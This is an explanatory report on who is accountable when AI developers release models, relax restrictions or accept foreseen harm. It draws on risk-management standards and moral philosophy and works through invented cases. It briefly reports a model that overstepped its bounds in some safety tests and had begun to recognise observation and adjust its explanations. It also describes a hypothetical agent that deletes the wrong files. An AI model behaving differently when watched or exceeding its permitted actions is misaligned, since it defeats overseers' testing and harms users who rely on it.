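# Who Is Accountable for AI Deployment Decisions: Releasing Models, Relaxing Restrictions and Accepting Harm

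## The decisions at issue and the people who take part in them

A deployment decision is an AI developer's choice to release a model, widen access to it, relax a restriction on it, or keep it running despite harm the developer knows about. A model here means a trained system such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A restriction is anything that limits what the model will do or who may use it, including refusals the developer trains into it, filters on questions and answers, usage rules, and limits on access.

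Few outsiders take part in these decisions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that in American aviation a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, largely write their own thresholds and judge their own models against them.

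### Three kinds of decision

The release of a new model is the easiest of these decisions to see. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had a date, an announcement and a set of test results. A developer can limit a release by admitting a few customers first, or by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access to it. The first users are often the developer's own staff, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about public releases.

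Loosening a restriction on a model already in use attracts less notice than releasing a new one. Suppose an assistant refuses every question about drug doses, and nurses complain that it is useless to them. The developer retrains it to answer, or lets it answer only users who can show a nursing licence, and may announce the change in one line of an update note. The assistant passed its safety tests a year ago, when it still refused these questions, so the results no longer describe the system people are using.

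Developers also leave in place some failures they have measured. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that 3.4% of Astra's outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal safety tests of computer use were misaligned (roughly, the model strayed from its instructions or overstepped its bounds), compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed about once in thirty tries. Test tasks may not resemble what customers ask for, so multiplying 3.4% by the number of users would not give a count of harms. OpenAI also found that Astra had begun to recognise when it was being observed and to adjust its explanations, which makes any test result a little less trustworthy.

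Releasing a model that sometimes fails can be reasonable. If the older model fails five times as often, waiting for one that never fails leaves people with the worse model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the general position in October 2026, when he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Digital Trends, *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*). He excluded catastrophic risks, so the harm he was prepared to accept is what this report calls collateral harm, meaning harm to users or outsiders that the decision-maker foresees but does not intend.

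A company can accept a failure rate without anyone deciding to accept it. For example, a team might set a maximum failure rate of 5% in January because 5% looks achievable. In June the model scores 3.4%, and the release goes ahead without anyone asking whether 3.4% is tolerable, given who will use the model and for what. The person who chose the 5% came closest to making that decision, and may have since left the company. A launch date can have the same effect, because any problems the engineers have not fixed by then go on a list of known issues and the product ships with them. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to count how often this happens.

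Risk managers call the risk that remains after safeguards are in place residual risk. Under ISO 31073, the field's international vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints, it can include risks nobody has identified. Risk acceptance means deciding that a residual risk is tolerable and going ahead. ISO 31073 defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review. By that definition, the team with the 5% pass mark never accepted the risk, although its users now bear it. US federal agencies accept risk explicitly. Under the definition in *security authorization to operate*, from the US standards agency NIST, a senior official who authorises a computer system to operate also accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation.

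Something similar to the 5% pass mark can happen with much more serious risks. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that states which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, rather than how much harm to expect from it. Companies often leave out a safety margin for weak tests or later gains in ability. They also tend to judge each risk separately, so a model can pass on each one without anyone having judged the total risk.

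### How a release passes through a developer

Each developer arranges releases differently. One of the more detailed accounts of who should do what is a proposal by Schuett (2022), *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which adapts a scheme common in finance and aviation to AI companies. The people who build a product manage its risks, a separate staff of risk managers and lawyers supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. Schuett found no sign at the time that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the scheme, and no good study of whether it reduces risk in any industry.

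A release starts with researchers and engineers, who train the model, build in its refusals and are the first to learn how it behaves. Schuett would also hold them accountable for its risks, from the senior researcher on the project up to a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting the executive's role because that would dilute responsibility. Researchers may also object to a release. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed a report by the news site Axios that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely.

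Evaluators, inside the company or at an outside firm, test the model for dangerous abilities and ordinary failures. Everyone involved later in the decision relies on their results. Evaluators also help choose the tests, which gives them more influence than their rank suggests, because summaries of the results will not include failures that nobody tested for.

Product managers decide which customers get the model, with what features and when, and they can face conflicting pressures. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a launch for which the company has already promised delivery and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, sales wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma recommends that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that they know whether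 they can afford one.

Lawyers advise on what the law requires and draft the terms of use. Schuett counts them as support staff if they only write opinions, but groups them with the people who carry the risk if they are themselves responsible for compliance. So a lawyer may be an adviser in one company, with no power to decide, and an approver in another, where the deployment cannot go ahead without their consent.

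Some developers also have a safety advisory body that assesses risks and recommends safeguards. At OpenAI, such a group gives advice, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). There are decent reasons for giving final approval to a chief executive, who has to weigh safety against revenue, customers and competitors, but the same role exposes the chief executive to every pressure to launch.

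The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, but its outside members work part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that risk managers report to the board or its risk committee while the research team reports to the chief executive, which would give the board a second way to learn of problems. Internal audit can also report problems to the board, but Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers can capture it.

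A board or committee may also hold stop authority, the power to halt a deployment without anyone else's agreement. Stokel-Walker reports that a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unlike an approver, who can block a release by doing nothing, the holder of stop authority must act to prevent one.

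The developer's partners also make deployment decisions. These partners are the cloud companies that rent out the model and the software firms that build it into products. GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, has a short evaluation process for new models that ends with a legal verdict, a report and a go/no-go decision. A partner can reject a model or add its own filters, but it still depends on the developer for much of what it knows about the model's failures.

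With this many people involved, a risk can go unmanaged. Schuett writes that this can happen because managing it is no one's job, because two teams each assume that the other is doing it, or because the person in charge lacks the time, information or expertise. The usual remedy is to name a risk owner, a person responsible for managing a given risk. ISO 31073 specifies that a risk owner has both accountability and authority, so someone who must answer for a risk but has no power over it does not qualify. Developers do not always name one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% on this point because it mentioned no risk owners. It gave the same framework 50% for its go/no-go procedure, which matched levels of risk to safeguards but did not make clear who decides. The company may have risk owners whom it does not mention publicly.

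### Authority, accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Authority is the power to make a decision. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify it to someone who can impose consequences. Moral responsibility is deserving blame or credit for the decision. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties, and it may fall on someone who is not morally to blame. All four usually fall to the same person in a one-person firm, but in a large company each may fall to someone different.

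In the earlier example, an assistant refuses questions about drug doses. The chief executive has delegated decisions about restrictions to the head of product, who wants to lift this one. An evaluator discovers that the assistant sometimes gives an adult's dose for a child, but he leaves this out of his report so that the change can go out on time. When the head of product asks him whether any bad results are missing, he says no, and she approves the change. A child falls ill. The family had used the assistant through a pharmacy chain, which offered it under its own name and had promised by contract to compensate customers for any injury.

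The head of product had the authority. The chief executive is accountable because he must explain the affair to a board that can dismiss him, even though he never saw the file. The pharmacy chain bears the liability because it has to pay. The evaluator bears most of the moral responsibility, despite having no power over the decision. Real cases are seldom this clear. The family might also sue the developer, and one could fault the head of product for trusting a summary when she could have read the results.

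Moral ownership is a narrower idea than moral responsibility. The moral owner of a decision is the person or body whom others can rightly ask to justify it, and can blame if the justification fails. In this case, the moral owner is the head of product. She can reply that she asked the right question and got a false answer. If that reply justifies the decision, she is still its moral owner but does not deserve blame for the child's illness.

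"Accountability" is the hardest of these words to define, partly because companies like to apply it to themselves. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can hold an actor to account. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines the mechanism as one in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A chief executive who publishes an essay on why he released a model has explained himself, but the essay gives no particular forum the power to question him or act on his answers.

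By this test, AI executives have little accountability to the general public. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) responds to Altman's remark about accepting bad things by noting that nobody elected him to make that choice. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. These figures support the case for giving the public a say, but they are weaker evidence for Austin's claim that the vast majority would reject the trade-off, because a person can want regulation and still tolerate some harm. Altman does answer to a board, and his company to the courts, but a board's first duties are to the company and its mission, and a court hears only those who can bring a case.

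### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on who is accountable for these decisions, and none is very good alone. Moral philosophers can work out who is responsible when many people contribute to one harm, but they start from premises that other philosophers reject, and often from cases much simpler than a company. Experiments can test whether people behave differently when they share or delegate a choice, though the subjects usually play for small stakes. Surveys record opinions about situations that most respondents have never faced.

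Developers' written rules show what a company promised and whom it named, but not what it actually did. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little. Records of actual decisions are better evidence of what happened, but most come from the companies, departing staff or journalists' unnamed sources, and a launch that a company quietly abandoned may leave no public trace.

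Investigators of accidents in other industries have often had internal memos and testimony that people studying AI companies lack. But they also knew the outcome, and a warning that looks unmistakable in hindsight may have been one among hundreds at the time. Named-person regimes are legal or professional systems in which an identified individual must answer for a defined decision or activity. These regimes are evidence that such a rule can work in practice, but whether it makes anything safer is harder to establish, since governments tend to introduce them after a disaster, together with other reforms. Court filings can reveal details that no company would volunteer, but they are one side's allegations until a court has tested them. The text of statutes written for AI is settled, but hardly anyone has yet tried to enforce them.

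## Who is responsible when many people contribute to one decision

Suppose a developer sells an agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a customer's computer. In testing, the agent deleted the wrong files in one task out of 500, and the developer released it anyway. A medical clinic asks the agent to clear out an old database. The agent deletes the current appointment book instead, and several patients miss treatment. Engineers built the agent, evaluators measured its failure rate, a product manager set the launch date, and the chief executive approved the release. At the clinic, a receptionist clicked "allow" when the agent asked for permission. None of them wanted this to happen, and each could blame someone else.

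When many officials contribute to a government policy, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). One common answer is that the person at the top is responsible for everything, and another is that the whole organisation is. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to look at what each person did and the excuses each one offers.

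### What makes one person responsible

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) says that a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Nearly everyone in the clinic story is a cause by that test, including the receptionist. Thompson therefore also considers what we expect of a person in each role. An oil company executive who neglected his duties may count as one of the most important causes of a spill, even if he contributed less to it than the crew on the rig.

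The same test can also excuse everyone. If two managers sign a release that needs only one signature, each can say that it would have gone ahead without him. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one manager, it works for the other, and then nobody is responsible. He would count a signature as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other one. A company can make the same excuse by saying that a competitor would soon have released a similar model. The competitor's plans affect how much harm the release added, so they may bear on whether it was justified, but the company still made the release.

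Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, an executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is not excused if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. The chief executive in the example had never heard of the clinic, but he could have known that the agent sometimes deleted the wrong files.

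When officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they had no control over which options were available. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship but still decides which to do. Similarly, a product manager may be unable to postpone an agent's release but able to switch off its ability to delete files, and she is responsible for whether she does so.

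Responsibility is also easier to assign for a specific outcome. If an agent has no way to undo a deletion, somebody shipped it that way, even though nobody caused "the harm that AI does in health care" as a whole. Even so, Thompson concedes that after a large disaster, the individual faults may add up to much less than the damage.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over more tasks, people would suffer more harm that nobody answered for. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, later applied them to machine learning. In the account of blame Nissenbaum used, a person deserves blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. The barriers make it harder to see who caused the harm, whether anyone was at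 fault, or both.

The problem of many hands is one of the barriers to accountability, and it is worse in AI because companies build on each other's models. The clinic may have bought its agent from a software firm that rented the model from the developer and added its own instructions. The developer can say that the firm used the model for something unsuitable, and the firm can reply that the developer never made the model's limits clear. Cooper and colleagues think it is difficult but possible to trace such harms to their source, and they suggest audits at each stage of development instead of a single audit at the end. For a release, that would mean recording who approved what, and for which uses, before anything goes wrong.

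Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because no useful model is right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its engineers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, just as someone chose to sell an agent that deletes the wrong files once in 500 tasks. What counts as inevitable can also change. Researchers could have dismissed unfair discrimination by models as an unavoidable result of biased data, but many worked on reducing it, which makes it harder for a developer to excuse it as inevitable.

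People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps to cause the death but intends nothing. "The agent deleted the files" accurately describes what happened at the clinic, but it leaves out the people who gave the agent the power to delete files. Developers can also blame chance, because training involves randomness and the same procedure run twice can produce models that behave differently, but they still choose which model to release.

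Nissenbaum called the remaining barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for the damage they cause. An AI developer may cite trade secrets to keep outside auditors away from its model, and its terms of use may require the clinic to keep backups and check every action. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors, under which the company best placed to prevent the harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault. Strict liability would compensate the patients, but it would not settle who inside the company had decided badly.

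### Unpredictable systems and the responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody who is rightly to blame. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. The operator of an ordinary machine can find out from the manual what it will do, and so has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something not in the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

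A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

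But somebody chose to sell the lift. The manufacturer could not foresee that it would strand this executive on this day, but it knew that the lift learned by trial and error, and Matthias writes that errors are unavoidable in systems of that kind. He grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for deployment decisions. Thompson's rule about ignorance also applies, because an approver who could expect this kind of failure is not excused by failing to foresee the particular case.

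Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose programmer made missed cancers very rare by accepting more false alarms. He argues that if everyone knows the system's limits, society as a whole has decided to take the risk. That would be more convincing if society took part in such decisions, but few outsiders take part in decisions about AI.

Part of the responsibility gap remains, because a released model may cause a kind of harm that no competent person had reason to expect, and then the approver may deserve no blame for it. She is still the moral owner of the release, but she may have had a good reason to go ahead despite knowing so little. The gap is narrower for many current models than for Matthias's lift, because they stay fixed between updates and the developer can test the same model that it sells. But testing does not close the gap,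 especially if the model can detect when it is being observed.

### When blame lands on the nearest person

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over if needed, had been looking down. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators said that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

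Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the case to explain a pattern of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish allows that these people may have made mistakes, but objects that the public sees those mistakes and overlooks the ones made by the designers and managers who put them in that position.

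Rules can create a moral crumple zone before any accident happens. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Another regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be at fault. Yet research has found that people are poor at stepping into an emergency at the last moment, and that their skills fade when automation handles most of a task.

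AI agents often put their users in a similar position. Say the receptionist had already clicked "allow" forty times that day, on requests full of file names that meant nothing to her. The developer would have a record of her consent, even though she had almost no control. An evaluator inside the company may be in the same position if he has two days to test the agent before he has to sign a form declaring it safe.

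Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer instead of the technicians who ran it. Elish thinks timing was one reason. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the software. Her cases are a handful of well-known accidents, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. An article on AIhub adds that people near the system also prevent failures all the time, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If staff at the clinic catch and reverse most of the agent's bad deletions, the developer may believe its product is safer than it is.

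### Whether the company itself can be responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can be responsible in its own right. Their argument rests on a peculiarity of voting. For example, three reviewers might vote on whether to release the agent, under a rule that they release it if both its tests and its safeguards are adequate and otherwise hold it back.

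| | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two conditions, each passes by two votes to one and the agent is released, although two of the three reviewers oppose releasing it. If the panel votes directly on release, it holds the agent back even though a majority finds each condition satisfied, which breaks the panel's own rule. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that when questions are linked in this way, no voting method can count every reviewer equally, decide each question by the same method from the answers to that question alone, and still guarantee consistent results whatever the reviewers think.

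A company needs consistent positions, because customers, regulators and its own staff rely on them. So it will sometimes have to adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that a company can have judgments of its own, which a count of its members' beliefs would not reveal. They hold that such a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. A developer with evaluators, a safety framework and an approval procedure seems to meet these conditions.

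Pettit went further in 2007 and argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, say such conclusions are drawn too quickly, and the panel is a useful test case. Reviewer 2 voted that the tests were adequate. Had she voted the other way, that condition would have failed and the agent would have stayed in the laboratory. Changing Reviewer 3's vote on the safeguards or either of Reviewer 1's votes would also have prevented the release, so by the ordinary test of causation all three reviewers caused it.

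Reviewers 2 and 3 do have an excuse, since each honestly answered the questions put to them. The excuse is good if they voted by email and never learned the totals. It is weaker if they sat in the same room and watched the agent pass, because either of them could have pointed out that most of the panel opposed the release. Somebody also designed a procedure in which the reviewers never gave their overall view. If the panel only advises and the chief executive decides, he might read that both conditions were met and never learn that two of the three reviewers opposed the release.

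The example gives reasonable grounds to think that a company can hold a position of its own, but it does not show that the people who work there are blameless when the company acts on that position.

### Blaming only the company, or only one person

Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible because this treats all its members alike. It blames or excuses everyone together, even when an engineer objected and an executive ignored her. He thinks a company can be fined or made to pay compensation without first settling whether it is a moral agent. But a fine still falls on people, and the engineer's shares may lose value after the executive who caused the trouble has moved to another firm.

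Having the leader accept the blame may not help either. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that doing so often cuts short the search for others who were responsible. He also criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. But its report described failures to share information without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning. A developer that explains an incident by saying "our testing was inadequate" creates the same problem.

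The opposite worry is that looking for one culprit will produce a scapegoat. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns that when a group or a system is at fault, blaming one person can be unfair to that person and hide serious problems. This is a strong objection to choosing the person after an accident, when the receptionist or the most junior evaluator is the easiest to find. It is a weaker objection to naming a risk owner beforehand, unless the company gives her the title but no power, which would make her a scapegoat chosen in advance.

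Thompson proposes something close to this. He would appoint overseers to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend corrections, so that people would know whom to blame if a known fault went uncorrected. The overseers would need independence and inside knowledge, which he admits conflict. At an AI developer, a long-serving employee is more likely than an outsider to hear that a team skipped a test, but she depends on the company for her salary. Thompson also notes the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands requires more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

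### What the engineer, the adviser and the chief executive each own

Under Thompson's two conditions, the engineer is responsible for her work and for what she told others about it. If she knew that the agent could confuse an old database with a current one and kept quiet, she bears much of the blame for the clinic's loss. If she reported the fault and the company released the agent anyway, she is not responsible for the release, because she did not make that decision. She may still be complicit, meaning that she knowingly contributed to something wrong. How complicit she is depends on how much her work contributed to the harm, what she knew, and what she would have lost by refusing. An engineer who goes on improving the deletion feature is more complicit than one who maintains the company's payroll system. Saying that the company would have found someone else does not excuse her.

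An adviser who is overruled is still responsible for the advice he gave. His job was to give a clear warning to the person who could act on it, in time to make a difference. He failed if he softened the warning to stay on good terms with the product team, or buried it on page 60. He is not responsible for the decision to release, but if he later helps write an announcement that the safety staff were satisfied, he is responsible for that falsehood.

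The chief executive is responsible for the release if he approved it, and for much of the arrangement that produced the advice. Suppose nobody warned him about the deletions. He may have a good excuse if he asked and got a false answer, like the head of product in the drug-dose example. But not having been warned is a poor excuse if the last two people who brought him bad news lost their jobs, because he could have expected the others to stay silent.

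An objection made before the decision gives the approver a chance to change course and deprives him of the excuse that he did not know. The person who objects is therefore less responsible, but she still bears some responsibility if she carries on with the same work. Objecting to a line manager may not be enough if she knows that he will not pass the objection on and she could safely take it to the board.

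If the engineer resigns, she stops contributing, but the agent still runs on the code she wrote. Resigning may also make matters worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George should not decide only by comparing the results, because it matters to George that he would be doing the work himself. An engineer can reasonably resign for the same reason, even if her replacement is less careful. She can also reasonably stay if she has a real prospect of changing something, such as getting an undo function into the next version, though that reason gets weaker if she loses every argument for a year. If she is the only person who knows about a dangerous fault, she has to tell someone who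 can fix it, whether she stays or leaves.

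## When foreseen harm may be accepted, and by whom

The developer in the clinic example released its agent knowing that it sometimes deleted the wrong files. The chief executive is accountable for that decision, but whether he deserves blame depends on whether he had a good enough reason. Philosophers, courts and safety regulators have tried to work out when a person may do something he expects will harm others.

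In another invented example, an assistant handles 100 million conversations a week. In 10,000 of them, the user is a danger to himself or someone else, for instance because he wants to poison a relative. The developer can run its filter at either of two settings.

| Each week | Strict filter | Relaxed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous conversations caught | 99% | 90% |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 100 | 1,000 |
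| Share of harmless conversations blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Relaxing the filter lets through an additional 900 dangerous conversations and spares users about 900,000 wrongful refusals. The change is therefore worthwhile only if one missed dangerous conversation does less harm than about 1,000 wrongful refusals. The product team has good reason to object to the strict filter, since 99 of every 100 conversations it blocks are harmless.

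### Whether it matters that nobody intended the harm

Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's justification of killing in self-defence, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Many people think only the second pilot's act can be permissible.

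The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reprints a 1949 version of the doctrine, which sets four conditions for allowing a bad effect. The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The person must have a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

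Relaxing the filter meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Answering medical questions is innocent, and nobody at the developer wants a poisoning. The extra misses are not a means either, because the nurses would still get their answers if all 900 dangerous users stayed away. So a developer who says "we did not intend it" may well be right, but its critics usually want a proportionate reason, and it has not yet given one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a misreading of the doctrine to think that a lack of intention is enough. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he only meant to relieve the pain.

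Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful alternatives. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that people must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm they cause. A developer that compares only the strict and relaxed settings has not looked far enough, because a third setting might do less harm.

Forecasting the harm as a rate does not change any of this, even though "a thousand misses a week" sounds less like a decision to hurt someone than naming a victim would. The developer knows roughly how many misses to expect and lacks only the victims' names, which the second pilot doesn't know either.

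A developer comes closer to intending the risk if it releases an unfinished agent in order to learn from the accidents. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought that the same harm needs a larger benefit to justify it when someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves his purpose. Users whose accidents supply the developer with data seem to be involved in this way, unlike users who slip past a relaxed filter.

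There are also reasons to distrust arguments about intention. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, so people who disagree about what a developer intended may only be disagreeing about whether it did wrong. T. M. Scanlon, among others, argues that intentions show how well someone reasoned but do not determine whether the act was permissible. On that view, the filter's critics can accept that everyone at the developer meant well and still ask whether the benefits justify the extra misses.

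### Adding up the gains and losses

The most direct way to decide is to multiply each possible harm and benefit by its probability and compare the totals. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that this works well for decisions with many similar cases. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. The method also suits the filter, which makes the same decision millions of times. But a nuclear war could not average out over many cases, so the method is less convincing for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

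Even for the filter, the figure of 1,000 refusals does not measure how often a missed conversation or a wrongful refusal leads to harm. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a death, relaxing the filter causes about 47 deaths a year, or one for every million refusals it avoids. Most wrongful refusals are only a nuisance, but one may go to a parent whose toddler has just swallowed pills. If one refusal in a million leads to a death, relaxing the filter prevents about as many deaths as it causes. The developer can count refusals in its logs, but it will seldom learn what happened to the user afterwards.

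The number of dangerous conversations is also an estimate. If there are actually 50,000 a week, the relaxed filter misses 4,500 more of them, and the change is worthwhile only if each miss is less than about 200 times as bad as a refusal.

Hansson's main objection is that adding up harms and benefits ignores who gains and who loses. In his example, the manager of a chemical factory with a gas leak can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. If only totals count, enough small benefits to other people can justify almost any harm to one person.

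### Justifying the risk to each person

Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, rules out adding up different people's gains. On this view, as Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of strangers a mild headache, we should save Ann, because no stranger has a complaint as strong as hers. Similarly, 900,000 people's minor grievances about a refusal do not together outweigh one person's death.

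This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will die. One approach, which philosophers call *ex post*, compares the complaints people will have once the harm has happened. It favours the strict filter, since someone is almost sure to die under the relaxed one. But the strict filter also misses 100 dangerous conversations a week, so the same reasoning seems to count against running the assistant at all, unless shutting it down would also lead to deaths.

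Johann Frick proposed an *ex ante* approach, which compares each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Someone who cared only about one of the children would choose the second. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for that child, compared with 8 for the first. The same is true for every other child, so Frick would choose the second vaccine for all of them, although about 1,000 will die.

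If the risk from the relaxed filter fell evenly on 100 million users with one conversation a week each, Frick's approach would allow a similar argument. Each user would avoid about one wrongful refusal every two years, and her yearly risk of death would rise by about one in two million. A nurse who badly needs an answer might accept that, but someone who wants help with a pub quiz might not. A relative whom a user poisons may never have used the assistant. She would then bear a risk without being spared any refusals, so the developer could not tell her that it did what was best for her.

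Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on what the decision-maker knows. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes who will either kill the one in the last box or slightly disfigure the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, you should save her, according to Frick's theory. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being in the last box, and so has a better expected outcome if the villain shoots at that box. The theory then implies that you should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger finds it hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could make it right to let that person die.

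This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to rely on average risks. It could make the relaxed filter look fair to everyone by never finding out who is most at risk. Frick offers some protection, since he excuses ignorance only when finding out would take more resources than one could justifiably expect the decision-maker to spend. If the developer could easily learn that teenagers bear most of the added risk, it would have to justify the setting to them.

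People also tend to do more for a victim they can identify. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped, or spend the money on safety measures that cut the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones because no future miner has as strong a claim. But he admits that with 1,000 future miners, when the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, his theory goes too far and must be supplemented by other principles. Rüger replies that Jones has the stronger claim because he faces certain death, and that knowing his name adds nothing. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* gives a different reason to favour people like Jones: only actual people can object to a principle, and a future victim may turn out not to exist.

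A death also counts no less when nobody can trace it to a cause. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It gives cancer to about five of them, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The 47 yearly deaths from the relaxed filter could be just as hard to detect among the poisonings and suicides in the countries where people use the model. A developer may therefore truthfully report no evidence of harm while the harm continues.

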